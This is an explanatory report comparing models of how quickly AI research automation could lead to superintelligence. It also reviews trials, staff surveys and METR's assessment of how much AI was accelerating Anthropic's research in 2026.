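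Much of this period comes before the AI 2027 takeoff begins. Davidson gives only a side guess for the time from full automation to superintelligence, which is less than a year. His main reason is that AI would increase software research more than tenfold, while software already doubles in efficiency about once a year. In his model, each doubling of cumulative research spending produces about 1.25 doublings of software efficiency. If spending has been growing by 25% a year, the field has accumulated about four years of research at its current pace. Another ten years' worth would multiply the total by 3.5, which would produce only a little over two doublings of efficiency. His guess therefore requires either an increase in research far above tenfold or better software that speeds up research in turn, and automated researchers could plausibly provide both.

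### GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is mainly a model of the world economy. Investment pays for chips and research, which increase effective compute. The added compute automates more tasks, which raises economic output and leaves more to invest. An imaginary planner sets each year's investment to maximise the long-run value of consumption. Expanding the supply of chips quickly costs disproportionately more than expanding it slowly.

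Software efficiency, S, starts at 1 in 2025 and improves according to this formula:

growth rate of S = θ × I^0.14 × S^−0.32 × (1 − log S / log S_max)

I is annual spending on software research, and θ is a constant that makes S grow by 70% a year at the start. The last factor slows progress as software approaches its limit, S_max. The default limit is 10,000 in *GATE*'s table of parameters but 100,000 in the accompanying text.

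These defaults make a software-driven explosion almost impossible. Doubling the research budget raises the growth rate of software efficiency by only 10%. Once software is 100 times as efficient as in 2025, the growth rate at unchanged spending has fallen from 70% a year to 8%. Even if the world then spent an amount equal to its entire 2025 output on software research, efficiency would grow by only about a third a year.

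Part of the reason is that the formula measures research input by spending rather than labour. Better AI can increase the research budget by growing the economy, but it doesn't increase the amount of research each dollar buys. The exponent of 0.14 is an estimate for human labour, 0.4, multiplied by 0.35 because research labour grows less than proportionally with spending. That discount makes sense for people, who are scarce and take years to train, but much less for AI researchers, which a company can copy. The low exponent is a default setting that users can raise to as high as 1.

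The limit of 10,000 is also a cautious choice. *GATE* gives three rough estimates of how far software could improve. Comparing an image-recognition system with the theoretical minimum for its task suggests a factor of about 10 billion, and comparing AI training with the computation a human brain does while growing up suggests about a trillion. The default limit uses the lowest estimate, which is based on the assumption that software will again improve as much as it has since 2014, about 10,000-fold.

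With that limit, better software can't automate the economy without far more hardware. By default, full automation takes about 10^36.5 effective calculations, compared with 5 × 10^25 for the largest training run at the start. Letting AI think for longer can make up two to three orders of magnitude of the difference. Software can supply at most four of the more than eight that remain.

The model forecasts rapid economic change even with a slow software explosion. With default settings, it immediately devotes 20% of world output to AI, which Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* calls unrealistic. It also has the economy growing 23% a year in 2027, which Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* considers extremely unlikely. Optional settings slow this growth, for example by making investors unsure how much AI will be able to automate.

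GATE offers little insight into what happens after AI can do everything people can. In the model, training more capable AI helps only by increasing the share of tasks that AI can do, and that share cannot exceed 100%. The AI Futures Project notes that neither GATE nor Davidson's model was meant to describe this later period well.

### Forethought's model of a software explosion

Davidson and Houlden (2025) model the later period in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They start when AI has fully automated AI research and count only progress from software. The result depends on the initial speedup from automation, the returns to research effort, how much the benefit of adding researchers shrinks when they work in parallel, and how far software is from its limits. Better software supplies more research labour, as in the loop described earlier, until the remaining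 improvements become too hard to find.

Davidson and Houlden report their results as years of progress at the recent pace, including both hardware and software. They give about a 60% chance that the explosion produces more than three years of progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it produces more than ten in that time. Growth in compute would add to this progress.

Forethought roughly equates a year of recent progress with five doublings of software efficiency. Three years of progress would therefore be 15 doublings, or an improvement of about 33,000-fold. That exceeds GATE's default limit, so with that limit the model cannot produce the outcome that Davidson and Houlden consider more likely than not.

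A million-fold improvement would be about four years of progress by the same rule. Davidson and Houlden cite Greenblatt's estimate that this might take a company from 30,000 AIs as good as top experts, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human, to 30 million that think 120 times as fast. Each would be ahead of the top human expert by about three times the gap between the top expert and the median one. An SIAR, the AI 2027 model's third milestone, needs to be ahead by only twice that gap, so an explosion this big would go past it. Davidson and Houlden's odds of getting that far within a year would be between 20% and 60%. They describe their model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the specific numbers.

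The AI Futures Project objects that this model converts all progress into an equivalent number of extra parallel workers, and thinks the quality of research taste is more natural to measure.

### The AI Futures Model

The replacement for the AI 2027 model uses one set of equations for the years before and after coding is automated. It also lets compute grow along a path the modellers set in advance.

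Its first stage ends with the Automated Coder (AC), which has to match a company's human coders while using at most 5% of the company's compute. This is a lower bar than the SC, because the AC doesn't have to be 30 times as fast or 30 times as numerous. The model estimates the effective compute at which the AC arrives by extrapolating METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. The modellers guess what length would be enough to replace the company's coders.

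During the second stage, AI's research taste improves until it matches the best human researcher's, which makes it a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). The new definition of SAR no longer requires the AI to be 30 times as fast and 30 times as numerous. The length of this stage depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good the first AC's taste is, and how quickly that taste improves. With Kokotajlo's settings, AI has the taste of a median company researcher when it makes coding about ten times as fast. The AI 2027 supplement put the first SC's taste at only the 25th percentile.

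The third stage is the explosion, in which AI improves AI without human researchers. In some runs the SAR leads to superintelligence within months, while in others progress slows and the company has to wait for more compute.

The same equations apply in all three stages.

1. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. As it rises, AI can do a larger share of coding tasks, and does them more efficiently.
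2. Human and AI work on all the coding tasks combine into total coding labour, L. Different tasks replace each other poorly, so the ones that AI can't yet do hold back the rest. The model then takes roughly the square root of L, because many coders working in parallel achieve less than one coder working much faster.
3. Coding labour and experiment compute, C, combine into experiment throughput:

   throughput = (a × (C^0.65)^ρ + (1 − a) × (L^0.5)^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = −0.155

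4. Research effort is throughput multiplied by research taste, which improves as effective compute rises.
5. Software efficiency, S, grows at a rate proportional to research effort / S^β, where β reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find. Better software raises effective compute, and the loop starts again.

The third equation shows why coding alone can't produce an explosion. If the weight a is set to match the 15-fold ceiling Lifland recalled for fixed compute, 100 times the coding labour doubles throughput, 10,000 times raises it 3.5-fold, and a million times raises it about fivefold. The ceiling is very uncertain, with a 90% interval from 2 to about 200. Research taste multiplies throughput, so this ceiling doesn't limit its effect.

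With Lifland's parameters from December 2025, the median run takes about five years from the AC to superintelligence. The AI Futures Project reports that 26% of runs take less than a year and 43% less than three. A taste-only singularity occurs in 38% of runs. By coincidence, the model also gives a 38% chance that the step from the SC to superintelligence is as fast as the old model's median. The two sets of runs differ, because growing compute and better coding can produce a fast takeoff without a taste-only singularity.

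Taste alone would make progress accelerate at least as strongly as in the AI 2027 model in 17% of all runs, and in 35% of runs in which the SC arrives in 2027. The share is higher in those runs because some parameters make automation more helpful both before and after the SC, and because the modellers assumed that AI which improves quickly at coding tends to improve quickly at taste. This matters for judging AI 2027, whose takeoff forecast takes an SC in March 2027 as given. Kokotajlo isn't sure that early automation of coding makes a fast takeoff more likely, because if coding takes longer to automate, companies will have much more compute by then, which could make takeoff extremely fast.

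### Why the modellers expect a faster takeoff than their model

Lifland's own median for the time from the AC to superintelligence was about two years, and Kokotajlo's was about a year and a half. The AI Futures Project uses Lifland's probabilities to explain the adjustment.

| Time from AC to superintelligence | Model with Lifland's parameters | Lifland's overall judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 26% | 30% |
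| 1 to 3 years | 17% | 30% |
| Over 3 years | 57% | 40% |

Lifland gives two main reasons. The model leaves out the extra chips that AI could help provide, which might make a substantial difference within a year. It also leaves out the possibility that companies with vast amounts of AI labour could switch to research that needs fewer large experiments. He thinks the model's other mistakes are more likely to make its takeoff too fast than too slow, but that these two omissions matter more.

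The adjustment mostly shifts runs from takeoffs of more than three years to takeoffs of one to three years. This makes a slow takeoff less likely but adds little support for the pace in AI 2027. Even after the adjustment, Lifland gave only a 30% chance to a takeoff of less than a year.

Kokotajlo broadly agreed, after allowing for his different parameters, and shifted some probability from slow takeoffs to fast ones. He trusts the model's takeoff forecasts less than its forecasts of when coding will be automated. He also wants to look more closely at research steps that take a fixed amount of time, because the model assumes the bottleneck is experiment compute.

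### METR's simpler model

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and some of them have enormous effects. One that governs how quickly METR's measurements accelerate can move the arrival of the AC from 2028 to 2049. In February 2026, Kwa published an alternative with eight parameters, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. He built it in about 15 hours and made several deliberately conservative assumptions. It treats coding and research taste as one kind of work, of which AI does a growing fraction, f:

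growth rate of S = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ / S^β

L is now human research labour. By Amdahl's law, labour is effectively twice as large when AI does half the work and 100 times as large when it does 99%. The fraction of the work that AI does, f, rises with effective compute but never reaches 100%.

Kwa's ranges put α between about 0.1 and 0.35, so automating 99% of the work would speed up research by only 1.6 to 5 times with fixed compute. Yet METR reports that in most runs, research output is 300 to 3,000 times as high by 2035, and software is at least 1,000 times as efficient. Most of the increase in output comes from growing compute. The median date for 99% automation is 2032. Like the AI Futures Model's dates, it doesn't reflect how much AI was speeding up research by late 2026.

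Kwa presents this as a forecast of automation, not of takeoff. The model doesn't include AIs that choose experiments better than any human, which drive the AI Futures Model after the SAR. He writes that without such AIs, and with f following an S-shaped curve, growth can't accelerate unless input growth does.

The equation allows growth to accelerate on fixed compute, but the parameter ranges Kwa chose rule this out. Once most work is automated, each doubling of S multiplies L / (1 − f) by 2^v, where v measures how readily better AI turns into more automation. The growth rate on fixed compute is then proportional to S^(αv − β), so it rises with S if αv is larger than β. In Kwa's ranges, αv is at most 0.23 and β is at least 0.3, so growth always slows down.

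The models also differ in how far AI can make up for the tasks it can't do. Three of them use versions of the same formula, 1 / (1 − f)^n, for the increase in labour when AI supplies unlimited work on a fraction f of tasks. The exponent n is 1 in Kwa's model, which assumes extra work on one task can't make up for missing work on another. It is 1.5 for coding in the AI Futures Model and 3 in Davidson's.

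| Share of tasks automated | METR | AI Futures Model | Davidson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 90% | 10 | 32 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

These upper limits assume no shortage of compute, and a company might not be able to run enough AI to approach them. Even so, changing a single number produces a large gap, which is widest just before full automation, when takeoff is beginning.

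### Differences in structure and in parameters

| Model | Starting point | Main result | Compute | Research taste | Main sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 takeoff model | SC | Median of 13 months to superintelligence | Fixed | Raises the multiplier at later milestones | Returns to research effort |
| Davidson (2023) | AI could automate 20% of cognitive tasks | Median of 2.9 years to 100%, then a guess of under a year to superintelligence | Grows with investment and better chips | Not separate | Effective compute needed for full automation |
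| GATE | The economy in 2025 | Software at most 10,000 times as efficient | Grows with investment, at rising cost | Not separate | Effective compute needed for full automation |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI has automated AI research | 60% chance of over 3 years' progress in under a year | Left out | Converted into extra workers | Returns to research effort and distance to the limits |
| AI Futures Model | AC | Median run of about 5 years to superintelligence | Grows along a set path | Separate, and drives the explosion | How quickly AI's taste improves |
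| METR | AI does 25–50% of AI research | 99% automation in 2032 | Grows along a set path | Merged with coding | Diminishing returns and how quickly better AI automates more work |

The difference between the AI 2027 model and its replacement comes mostly from how long each doubling of the multiplier takes relative to the one before. In the old model, each doubling takes about 0.73 times as long as the previous one. In the newer model's median case, the ratio would be 1.2 if taste were the only thing improving. If the old model used that ratio and kept its first doubling of about three months, takeoff would last 4.7 years instead of ten months. If every doubling took equally long, it would last 2.1 years.

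The match with the newer model's five years is partly luck, because growing compute shortens takeoff in the newer model while starting from the less demanding AC lengthens it. But the calculation shows that the old equations could just as easily have produced a slow takeoff. The new structure matters because it bases the ratio on AI's past progress in other skills instead of a guess about one step. New measurements can still change the odds of a taste-only singularity a lot with the same equations, as Jaffe and Sherburn's results showed.

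Other disagreements would remain even if all the models used the same numbers. In GATE, better AI speeds up software research only by making the world richer, so the model can't represent a company whose AI improves itself within months. Kwa's model can't distinguish an SAR from an SIAR. How the models treat compute matters most for slow takeoffs, because new chips can restart stalled progress in the AI Futures Model but not in the AI 2027 model.

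## What coding tools have been measured to do

Kokotajlo and Lifland's multiplier of 5 for the superhuman coder came from a list of guesses. Since 2025, people have tried to measure how much AI speeds up programmers and researchers. The most careful experiments tested old tools, and most of the figures for the newest tools come from their users.

### The 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's first randomised trial of AI coding tools. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs or adding features, in large open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude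 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The tasks took about two hours each, and METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts' predictions were further off, with economists predicting a 39% saving and machine-learning researchers 38%.

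Most earlier studies found gains. But some used artificial tasks, such as writing a basic web server, and others counted lines of code or the number of changes submitted, which can rise even when developers get no more done. Becker and colleagues had the developers define every task before the coin flip, so wordier code couldn't count as a gain.

The slowdown is weak evidence about later tools or AI research. The developers knew their code very well, which left AI less to add, and only 44% had used Cursor before. Their misjudgment of their own speed is more relevant to 2026. They thought AI made them 1.25 times as fast when it made them 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated its effect by a factor of about 1.5.

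### Why later trials are hard to read

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the ten developers who had also been in the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. The two groups were therefore about 1.2 and 1.04 times as fast with AI, but both intervals include no effect.

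METR thinks the true speedup was larger, because the study missed the developers and tasks that would benefit most from AI. Some developers refused to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI, especially as METR had cut the pay to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Another didn't finish any of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

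Suppose a developer has 100 hours of work and leaves 20 hours of tasks out of the trial, which AI would do ten times as fast. If AI makes the other 80 hours go 1.04 times as fast, the trial finds a speedup of 1.04, but the speedup on all the work is about 1.27. Even if AI did the omitted tasks instantly, the overall speedup would be only 1.3. Leaving tasks out can therefore hide a moderate speedup, but it can hide a very large one only if those tasks make up most of the work. The trial also can't measure how much AI helped developers who didn't take part.

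*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) looked for larger effects in the same data. The speedup was 6% overall, 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a substantial saving, and 25% for the developer who gained the most. So the tasks that developers did submit showed no sign of a large hidden effect.

The other problem was that many developers now did something else while an AI agent worked on a task, and some found it hard to say how long each task had taken. A task might take two hours but need only 20 minutes of the developer's attention.

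METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) used a design that avoids most of these problems. Everyone had the same task, speeding up a program that fine-tunes an AI model. METR randomly assigned each person either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and counted only the hours they spent actively working. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup.

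This pilot is closer to AI research than the earlier trials, but it covers only one task and has no group working without AI. Compared with working without AI, the speedup from Fable 5 would be 1.8 times whatever speedup Opus 4.6 already provided. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.2 times as fast, Fable 5 would make them about 2.2 times as fast.

### What Anthropic's staff report

Self-reported speedups are much larger and have risen quickly. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that the speedup in Anthropic's staff surveys rose from 1.25x to 4x in the seven months to April 2026. Between those two surveys, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 gave a median of 2x among heavy users. By November 2026, according to Cotra, staff were informally reporting a speedup of about 12x from the company's internal models.

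These numbers may not all measure the same thing. Lifland and colleagues treat the 4 as a coding speedup, while Kwa describes a median of 4 from a March survey as an increase in people's output. Cotra treats the 12 as a labour uplift, covering everything that staff do. She finds it plausible because it is close to the roughly 10 she infers from the company's overall pace of progress.

Lifland and colleagues rely more on the trend than on the level. They subtract 1 from each figure, so that zero means no benefit, and measure how quickly the remainder doubles. It rose from 0.25 to 3 in seven months, doubling about every two months. They lengthen the doubling time to about three and a half months because the newest model was unusually far ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. They argue that the growth is informative even if staff exaggerate, as long as the exaggeration isn't growing too.

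This argument is weaker at the start of the period. The first figure, 1.25, is the speedup that developers in METR's first trial believed they had while AI was slowing them down. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor of 1.5, the corrected survey figures go from a slight slowdown to a speedup of 2.7, and the doubling time is meaningless. Kokotajlo's estimate of the coding speedup in August 2026 was 2, half the April survey's figure. Greenblatt privately put labour uplift at 1.7.

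METR criticised Anthropic's surveys in its May 2026 *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic had argued, mainly from a survey of 16 employees, that Opus 4.6 was not close to automating AI research. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was a chance of under 50%, so a respondent who chose it might have meant 1% or 49%.

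Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. After Anthropic contacted them, four agreed that the chance was under 50%, and the fifth never answered the question directly. METR thought that following up only with these five could have biased the result. Anthropic also told staff that the survey was one of the main inputs for "ruling out or in" a higher risk level, and asked them about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR's own trials had made it sceptical that people can judge how AI affects their work.

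Most of these flaws would make AI look less capable, whereas people who estimate their own speedup have tended to exaggerate it. METR's criticism is therefore a reason to expect large errors from small surveys, in a direction that depends on the question, but not a reason to think that the true speedup in autumn 2026 was far below 12.

METR also objected that AI could speed up progress enormously without replacing researchers, for example if it carried out all the research while people still chose the direction. Such an AI would come close to the definition of the SC, but Anthropic's survey question would not have detected it if it still lacked a junior researcher's judgement.

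### Eight times as much code

Anthropic reported that by the second quarter of 2026 its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day, a measure that doesn't rely on people's estimates of their own speed. Kwa's basic calculation converts this into a labour uplift of about 2.8, assuming that coding used to take half of researchers' time and that code can replace other work fairly easily.

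The second assumption matters very little, because a company's code output also depends on how its researchers spend their time. If extra code is of little use without more thinking and planning, researchers will spend less time coding once it becomes fast. Output can then rise eightfold only if coding becomes extremely fast, which frees a lot of time for other work. If code is a good replacement for other work, researchers will spend more time on it, and a much smaller speedup is enough to raise output eightfold. Kwa calculates what an eightfold increase implies in each case.

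| Elasticity between coding and other work | Coding speedup per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The hourly speedup varies 27-fold between the rows, but labour uplift hardly changes. This is partly a coincidence, since the two effects cancel best when output rises by a factor of e², or about 7.4. Kwa considers the first row implausible because Anthropic's researchers surely spend more than 3.5% of their time coding. Data on how they divide their time would narrow the range further, and *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) provides a hint. By August, interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked, and even non-technical staff would have needed half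 their week to read everything their agents produced. Some of the time that AI saves therefore goes into supervising it.

Wilmers and colleagues also followed individual employees and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. So the increase in code isn't just a result of Anthropic hiring more productive people.

It is harder to tell how much the extra code is worth, because AI may use more lines to do the same job. In METR's first trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Kwa's central estimate from those data is 1.83, which would reduce the eightfold increase to 4.4. If AI also helps less with high-stakes code than with routine code, labour uplift falls to about 2. But Kwa doubts that wordier code explains most of the increase. Output per person was already 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI wrote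 most of the code, and it more than tripled over the next two quarters without the code becoming noticeably wordier.

People also use AI to write code they wouldn't have bothered with before. Kwa's examples from METR include building a tool to show how a project's tasks depend on each other, and redoing a project's entire statistical method as a single check. If AI lets someone write such a tool in one hour instead of 25, it is worth writing even if it adds only as much value as an hour of ordinary coding. Counting the 25 hours it would have taken by hand would then overstate its value 25-fold. Some researchers may also code more because AI has made it fun.

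If the new code is 1.5 times as wordy and half of what remains is nearly worthless, the eightfold increase shrinks to about 2.7-fold, and the square root gives a labour uplift of 1.6. Kwa's best guess is about 2.5 from coding agents alone, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree. None of these figures includes AI's help with work other than coding. If AI also made that other half of the work 1.3 times as fast, the undiscounted uplift of 2.8 would rise to 3.2.

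### What models can do by themselves

METR also tests what AI can do without human help. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long skilled humans need for tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, up from about an hour in March 2025. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled humans who had attempted the same tasks.

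Models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score, but from a lower level. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers considered none of the results useful. Models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 and concluded that the model was a substantial step up on checkable tasks but probably couldn't fully automate AI research.

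The trend in time horizons is more reliable than their exact length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error that large, a horizon measured at 27 hours could really be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

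Equal multiples of an AI's time horizon don't always represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that those taking people between two and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a horizon of three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

An AI can have a long time horizon and still provide only a modest speedup, because someone has to check its work. Suppose a task takes a person 27 hours, the AI succeeds half the time, and checking its work takes three hours. If the person redoes the failures by hand, the average task takes 16.5 hours, a speedup of 1.6. If the AI succeeds 90% of the time, the speedup is 4.7. Automatic tests are often not a sufficient check. In March 2026, METR reported that project maintainers would have rejected about half of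 the AI-written code changes that passed the tests in a popular benchmark.

METR (2026) warned in July that most benchmarks of AI research report either no human results or only a human score after eight or 40 hours of work. It added that an agent might do well on textbook problems without being able to improve the highly optimised methods that leading companies use.

### Converting the measurements

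Kokotajlo and Lifland's figure of 5 is a progress multiplier, and none of the measurements above is in that unit. Comparing a coding speedup with it requires converting the speedup into labour uplift, and then into software progress.

The next table shows both conversions under the same simple assumptions as before: coding is half of the work, AI helps only with coding unless the measurement includes other work, and labour has Redwood Research's weight of 0.55. The ranges for the staff reports depend on whether the figure refers to coding only or to all work.

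| Measurement | Reported figure | Conversion needed | Implied progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 2025 trial | 0.84 times as fast | Coding to labour, then labour to progress | 0.95 |
| METR's second trial | 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast | The same, plus a correction for missing people and tasks | 1.01 to 1.06 before the correction |
| Fable 5 compared with Opus 4.6 | 1.8 times as fast | Multiply by the speedup from Opus 4.6, then labour to progress | 1.4 times that of Opus 4.6 |
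| Anthropic staff, April 2026 | 4 | Labour to progress, after coding to labour if it covers only coding | 1.5 to 2.1 |
| Anthropic staff, autumn 2026 | 12 | The same | 2.0 to 3.9 |
| Anthropic's code output | 8 times as much | Correct for the value of the code, then both conversions | 1.3 to 1.8 |
| Time horizon | 27 hours | Share of research tasks AI can do, its reliability and the cost of checking | No simple conversion |

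Applying the trials of open-source developers also requires extrapolating from maintaining mature software to doing AI research. The pilot with Fable 5 requires less extrapolation, but only if the rest of research speeds up as much as the pilot's one task did.

None of these tools was an SC, so even a perfect conversion would not test the forecast. Lifland and colleagues think a company needs a coding speedup of about 20 to 32 times to reach the Automated Coder, an easier milestone than the SC. A company that measured a multiplier of 2 in 2026 could still reach 5 later.

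If the reports of a 12-fold speedup are accurate and cover all research work, they count against the view that the forecast's multiplier of 5 is too high. With a labour weight of 0.55, Anthropic would have had a multiplier of almost 4 before it had an SC. A weight of 0.7, which Redwood Research considers somewhat plausible, gives 5.7, and a weight of 0.3 gives only 2.1. If staff exaggerate by a factor of 1.5, as developers did in METR's first trial, the true speedup is 8, and the multiplier with a weight of 0.55 is about 3. The result therefore depends more on how much labour matters relative to compute than on exaggeration of that size.

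## How much AI was speeding up a leading lab in 2026

The takeoff model is about how fast AI itself improves, whereas staff surveys measure how much faster people think they work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tries to measure the rate of AI improvement directly. From 12 August to 29 October, a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. Most of the team concluded that, at least on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

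### The measured pace

The main public evidence is a benchmark score. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one number, and Anthropic calculates its own version, the AECI, for released and unreleased models. *METR의 Anthropic 내부 AI R&D 가속 평가* (2026), a Korean summary of METR's assessment of AI R&D acceleration inside Anthropic, reports that AECI scores rose by 15 points a year before October 2025 and by 29 points a year afterwards. The new pace is 1.9 times the old one (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

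The true uncertainty is wider than that interval. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval covers only errors in the models' individual scores. The index has no natural unit, so 29 points are twice as much progress as 15 only if a point represents the same amount of progress at the top of the scale as at the bottom. When METR tried other assumptions about how difficulty varies between tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

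Adding other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

Anthropic's own estimate was similar. In August the company said in a public report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the central estimate in the private version was just under 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. Anthropic's safety policy sets an early-warning threshold at the point where the pace of progress has doubled and AI could plausibly be the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models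 of 15 July had already crossed that threshold.

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers speed up. Readers who accept a figure near 2 are relying on the judgment of a small team that saw evidence they can't.

### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors played a large part in late 2025. The team is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic's staff had no consensus. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to implement and now try far more ideas. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

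The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist suggests a different cause in a late 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). Anthropic may have sped up because it got the same benefit from training reasoning models, which use reinforcement learning to get better at working through problems, that OpenAI had got a year earlier. On Epoch AI's public index, progress at the frontier roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when OpenAI introduced these models. Anthropic's pace didn't change then, but it doubled in late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 were too weak.

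This would explain why the estimate falls when METR includes other companies, and it fits METR's view of late 2025. It conflicts with METR's view that AI was the main cause by October 2026, but the reasons for that view are redacted. The public data aren't enough to settle the disagreement. If AI accounted for only 20% of the acceleration, it would be speeding up overall progress by a factor of less than 1.2.

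Part of the rise could also be a one-off jump. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that the scores also fit a jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger family of models, followed by progress at 1.6 to 1.7 times the old pace. A jump alone does not fit, because the newest internal models stay on the faster trend. dprkay guesses that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached twice the old pace only recently.

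By METR's central figures, AI accounts for 80% of a 90% gain, so it makes overall progress about 1.7 times as fast. The AI Futures Project uses the same number.

### From a doubled pace to a tenfold labour uplift

A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on researchers. Cotra works backwards from one to the other in three steps.

1. Capabilities depend on software and training compute. If software normally supplies half of progress and compute keeps growing as before, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. If it supplies two thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are both uncertain.
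2. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, the labour uplift is the square of the software speedup, or 4 to 9.
3. Faster progress uses up the easier discoveries sooner. Hiring used to grow quickly enough to offset the rising difficulty, but it can't also offset a doubled pace, so AI's contribution has to keep growing. Cotra suggests that the uplift now needed may be about 10, which is close to the 12 that staff reported informally.

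The next table applies the first two steps to the range of paces METR considers plausible, with 80% of the acceleration attributed to AI and half of normal progress attributed to software.

| Overall pace compared with the past | Pace due to AI | Software speedup | Labour uplift before the third step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.24 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 1.4 | 1.32 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 1.9 | 1.72 | 2.4 | 6 |
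| 3 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 18 |

Squaring magnifies the uncertainty. The highest pace in the table is a little over twice the lowest, but it requires eight times the labour uplift. So the apparent match between Cotra's 10 and the staff's 12 is weak evidence for either number.

The third step also depends heavily on how long AI has been driving progress. Suppose keeping software on its old schedule required research effort to grow 2.9-fold each year, roughly matching past growth in staff and experiment compute. If software improves 2.5 times as fast for two months, it gets three months ahead of schedule, and maintaining that speed requires a labour uplift of about 11. After six months, it is nine months ahead, and the required uplift is about 31. Cotra's figure fits if AI became the main cause of progress only recently. Otherwise, AI's uplift must be well above 10, the difficulty of finding new ideas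 must be growing more slowly than assumed here, or something else must have supplied part of the effort.

### Extra compute for research

An obvious candidate is more machines for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI makes researchers more productive, their company has a strong incentive to expand their compute in proportion. He uses Redwood Research's weights:

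software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If labour and research compute both rise by a factor of K, software progress does too, because the exponents add up to 1. On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of that increase and compute for 45%. Dividing METR's 80% in the same proportions attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to research compute.

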